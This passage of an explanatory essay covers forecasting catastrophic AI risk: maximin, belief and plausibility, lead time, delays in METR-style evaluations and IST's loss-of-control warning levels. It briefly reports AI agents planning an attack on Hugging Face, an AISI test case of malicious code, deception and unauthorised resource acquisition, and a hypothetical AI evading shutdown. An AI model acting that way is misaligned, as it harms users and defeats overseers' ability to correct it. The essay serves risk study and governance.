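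Tokson also cites a survey in which, he says, most AI experts gave at least a 10% probability of extinction or something equivalent. The AI experts' median in the 2022 forecasting tournament was lower, but most people would probably call either figure nontrivial.

A more serious objection is that precaution has its own risks. Tokson accepts that regulation might be unjustified if it prevented benefits larger than the harms it avoided. If acting could lead to extinction just as waiting could, as Narayanan and Kapoor's view of restrictions implies, the two worst cases are equally bad, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either option. The choice then depends on whether acting or waiting is more likely to lead to extinction.

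This seems a good reason not to use maximin as a general rule. It is a much weaker objection to cheap, reversible precautions, such as keeping better records of what AI agents do, because it is hard to see how those could lead to catastrophe.

Other industries limit how far they take precaution. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for other risks. Such guarantees would be hard to give for current AI models, because developers train them instead of designing each part.

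### Belief and plausibility

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests keeping the numbers but separating randomness from ignorance. Suppose we have seen three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star, two are blank, and we know nothing about the others. How likely is a star on the next roll?

- The *belief* in a star is 1/6, because we know of one side with a star.
- The *plausibility* of a star is 4/6, because only two sides are known to be blank.
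- A reasonable *probability* is 1/3, because one of the three sides we have seen has a star.

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies the same idea to AI by splitting an expert's view into three parts that add up to 1: confidence in catastrophe, confidence in no catastrophe, and ignorance. Belief is the confidence in catastrophe, and plausibility is that confidence plus the ignorance. To get a probability, Lohn divides the confidence in catastrophe by the sum of the two confidences.

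The same probability can therefore describe very different states of knowledge:

| Confidence in catastrophe | Confidence in no catastrophe | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 25% | 99.7% |

The top row describes an expert who knows a good deal and thinks catastrophe fairly unlikely, while the bottom row describes one who has almost no evidence either way. A policymaker who hears only "25%" can't tell them apart. Lohn recommends also asking how strong the evidence is for catastrophe and how strong it is against.

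Combining the views of several experts is harder. Suppose two experts with independent evidence are 15% and 20% confident in catastrophe. If they are ignorant about the rest, their combined belief in catastrophe is 0.32 and its plausibility is 1. If they instead assign the remaining 85% and 80% to no catastrophe, their views partly conflict. Dempster's rule spreads the conflict proportionally over the other possibilities, which makes belief and plausibility both 0.042. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, which gives a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.32. Lohn calls such varied results an important shortcoming. For experts who have read the same evidence, he suggests another method, closer to averaging.

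Belief and plausibility are not enough to determine whether to act. In the waiting example, a 5% risk could come from a confidence of 0.01 in catastrophe, 0.19 in no catastrophe, and an ignorance of 0.80. The belief in catastrophe is then 1% and its plausibility 81%. If we treat these as bounds on the probability, which Lohn says is not always appropriate, the expected loss from waiting is between 10 and 810. The loss from acting is 20, which falls within this range, so we would act now if we decided by the upper bound, much as with maximin, but wait if we decided by the lower bound.

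With an ignorance of 0.80, there may be a lot left to learn, so it may be worth investigating further before deciding. A gambler would likewise want to look at the other three sides of the die before betting on a star. If the 5% were pure randomness, more investigation would not help.

### Creating lead time

People can sometimes pay for a better chance of a timely warning. In the original example, if d is 50%, waiting costs 25.5 and acting now costs 20, so it is better to act now. If better monitoring costs 5 and raises d to 80%, waiting costs 15.8, including the monitoring, so it is better to wait.

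One way to do this is to test parts of a dangerous process separately, as physicists did when they measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Similarly, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* explains that AI safety cases often assume evaluators will see weaker "precursor" abilities before dangerous ones. If that assumption holds, d may be high, but if a dangerous ability can appear without a precursor, or evaluators look for the wrong one, d may be close to zero.

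Researchers can check this assumption by re-examining older systems, as EleutherAI's proposal for repeated audits would require. They might find warning signs like those that preceded the attack on Hugging Face. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that earlier models had encountered the same weakness in its test environment and given up. OpenAI later said that agents had worked together to plan the attack in early May, about two months before it happened. If so, closer monitoring might have given weeks of warning.

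Revisiting earlier measurements can also correct them. When METR moved its time-horizon tests to a larger set of tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

New indicators are most useful when competing models disagree about them. Suppose a forecaster gives models A and B equal weight and can track one of three events:

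| Event | Probability under A | Probability under B | Belief in A if it happens | Belief in A if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems get better at coding tests | 90% | 85% | 51% | 40% |
| Serious incidents per agent rise despite new safeguards | 60% | 20% | 75% | 33% |
| An AI system copies itself and evades shutdown for a month | 5% | 0.1% | 98% | 49% |

The probabilities are invented. The event in the bottom row would nearly settle the question, but it has less than a 3% chance of happening, and by the time it happened it might be too late to respond. The middle event is less conclusive, but the forecaster is much more likely to learn something from it in time. Better coding scores would get a lot of attention but hardly change the forecast.

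### Delays in measuring AI

Even a good indicator is of little use if its measurements arrive late or become unreliable near the danger level. On 8 May 2026, METR added the result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A time-horizon evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, and METR lacks the capacity to evaluate every important model.

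The main difficulty is a shortage of long tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. The choice of tasks often makes time horizon estimates uncertain by about a factor of two in either direction. For recent models, reasonable alternatives to METR's curve lower the 50% time horizon by up to 35%. However, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that three types of curve nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the choice of curve may matter less for those.

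A factor-of-two error in a measured time horizon is large for anyone deciding when to act. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. At the seven-month rate, that error means a system could cross a threshold about seven months earlier or later than the measurement suggests.

Another indicator had a similar problem in 2026. Researchers were tracking the length of tasks that AI systems can do without writing out their reasoning. Their median forecast, based on data up to April, was that this length could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. In September, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* put OpenAI's new model at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model scored close to the test's maximum.

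Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, simulated how limited budgets could delay warnings. The simulation assumes that the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by the time they take a person, keeps doubling every seven months from 2025 to 2030. A new system is tested every three months. In METR's data, a task that takes a person twice as long costs roughly twice as much to run. The cost of a full evaluation would therefore double every seven months, rising to about 380 times its starting level after five years. When money runs short, the simulated evaluators drop the hardest tasks first.

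Bova then asked when evaluators would notice that a system had reached a time horizon of 2²⁰ seconds, or about 12 days. When they used a score that adds up success rates and gives harder tasks more weight, they noticed late unless they had close to a full budget, and sometimes they never noticed. For example, a test might have four levels worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points and an alarm that goes off at 6. If evaluators can run only the two easiest levels, even a system that solves every task scores 3, so the alarm never goes off.

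When the simulated evaluators instead fitted a curve to the results, as METR does, they noticed on time even with much smaller budgets. Bova recommends this method, but the simulation generated its results from the same kind of curve, so it could not show what happens if the curve is wrong. Twelve days is nearly ten times as long as METR's longest tasks, so evaluators who used the curve at that length would be relying mostly on a model.

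Less effective tests can cause delays even without such budget limits. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), an earlier theoretical paper by Bova and two colleagues, compares two scenarios in which AI systems become steadily more dangerous. With better tests, evaluators take half a time step on average to notice that a system has crossed a threshold. With worse tests, they take one and a half time steps on average, and there is an almost 10% chance that they never notice.

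### Agreeing on a response beforehand

People also lose lead time if they wait for a warning before discussing what to do. Suppose a warning comes ten weeks before the last moment to act. If evaluators need two weeks to confirm it, officials need six to agree on a response, and companies need four to carry it out, the response will be two weeks late. If officials have already agreed on a response and need only one week, it will be complete three weeks early.

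Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, propose a system for this, based on methods that intelligence agencies developed after the Second World War to anticipate threats such as missile launches. Analysts first decide what to look for, then record documented cases. The report, published by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), lists seven types of behaviour to watch for in AI systems, including deception, manipulation, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources without permission. It also sets warning levels:

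| Level | Main signs |
|---|---|
| 0 | No worrying behaviour |
| 1 | Worrying behaviour only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same behaviour |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across incidents, or two or more types of behaviour together |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more types of behaviour in one case, deliberate concealment, measurable harm |
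| 5 | Controls have failed and corrections do not work |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that by Level 4, dangerous systems may already be in wide use and people may have too little time to contain them. The important responses therefore need to begin at Level 2 or 3. But the report leaves concrete measures to later publications, so its levels are not yet linked to specific actions.

It can also be unclear which level applies. In August 2026, IST rated the attack on Hugging Face and other recent incidents at Level 2. In one of them, the malicious-code case from AISI's tests, IST found three types of behaviour: acquiring resources without permission, deception and manipulation. Under the scheme's criteria, that could point to Level 3 or even Level 4, but the scheme doesn't make clear how many of a level's signs must be present. Level 2 is defensible because the incidents were isolated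 and happened during tests, but a company whose obligations began at Level 3 would have an incentive to argue for Level 2.

AI companies' commitments have had the same weakness. *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?* found many of them vague. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, described measures that "may" be applied. OpenAI's framework was more useful in one respect, because it also called for a response if the company *forecast* that a model would reach a critical level of risk. Acting on a forecast avoids the delay of waiting for a measurement. But a company that would have to stop work if it forecast a high risk has a reason to forecast a low one, so it would be better for someone outside the company to make the forecast.

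A good trigger also has to allow for measurement error and for progress during the response. Suppose the danger begins at a time horizon of 100 hours, measurements can be too low by a factor of two, and a response takes four months. If time horizons double every seven months, they grow by a factor of about 1.5 in that time. The trigger should then be:

100 / (2 × 1.5) ≈ 33 hours

This is already more than twice the 16 hours at which METR considers its measurements unreliable. Until better tests exist, anyone who wants to use this trigger will need to act on a forecast, or set the trigger at 16 hours and accept more false alarms.

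The following table compares the main ways of forecasting.

| Way of forecasting | When it suits | Typical error | Cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting past cases | There are many similar cases, and single failures do limited harm | Conditions have changed | A disaster that nobody prepared for |
| Watching an indicator | The indicator changes early, and people can respond quickly | The warning is missing, late or false | A late response, or an unnecessary one |
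| Using one dynamical model | There are few past cases, but people can test parts of the model | An important process is missing | Too little protection, or wasted precautions |
| Combining models with observations | The models disagree about something people can soon measure | All the models share a fault | Misplaced confidence because the models agree |
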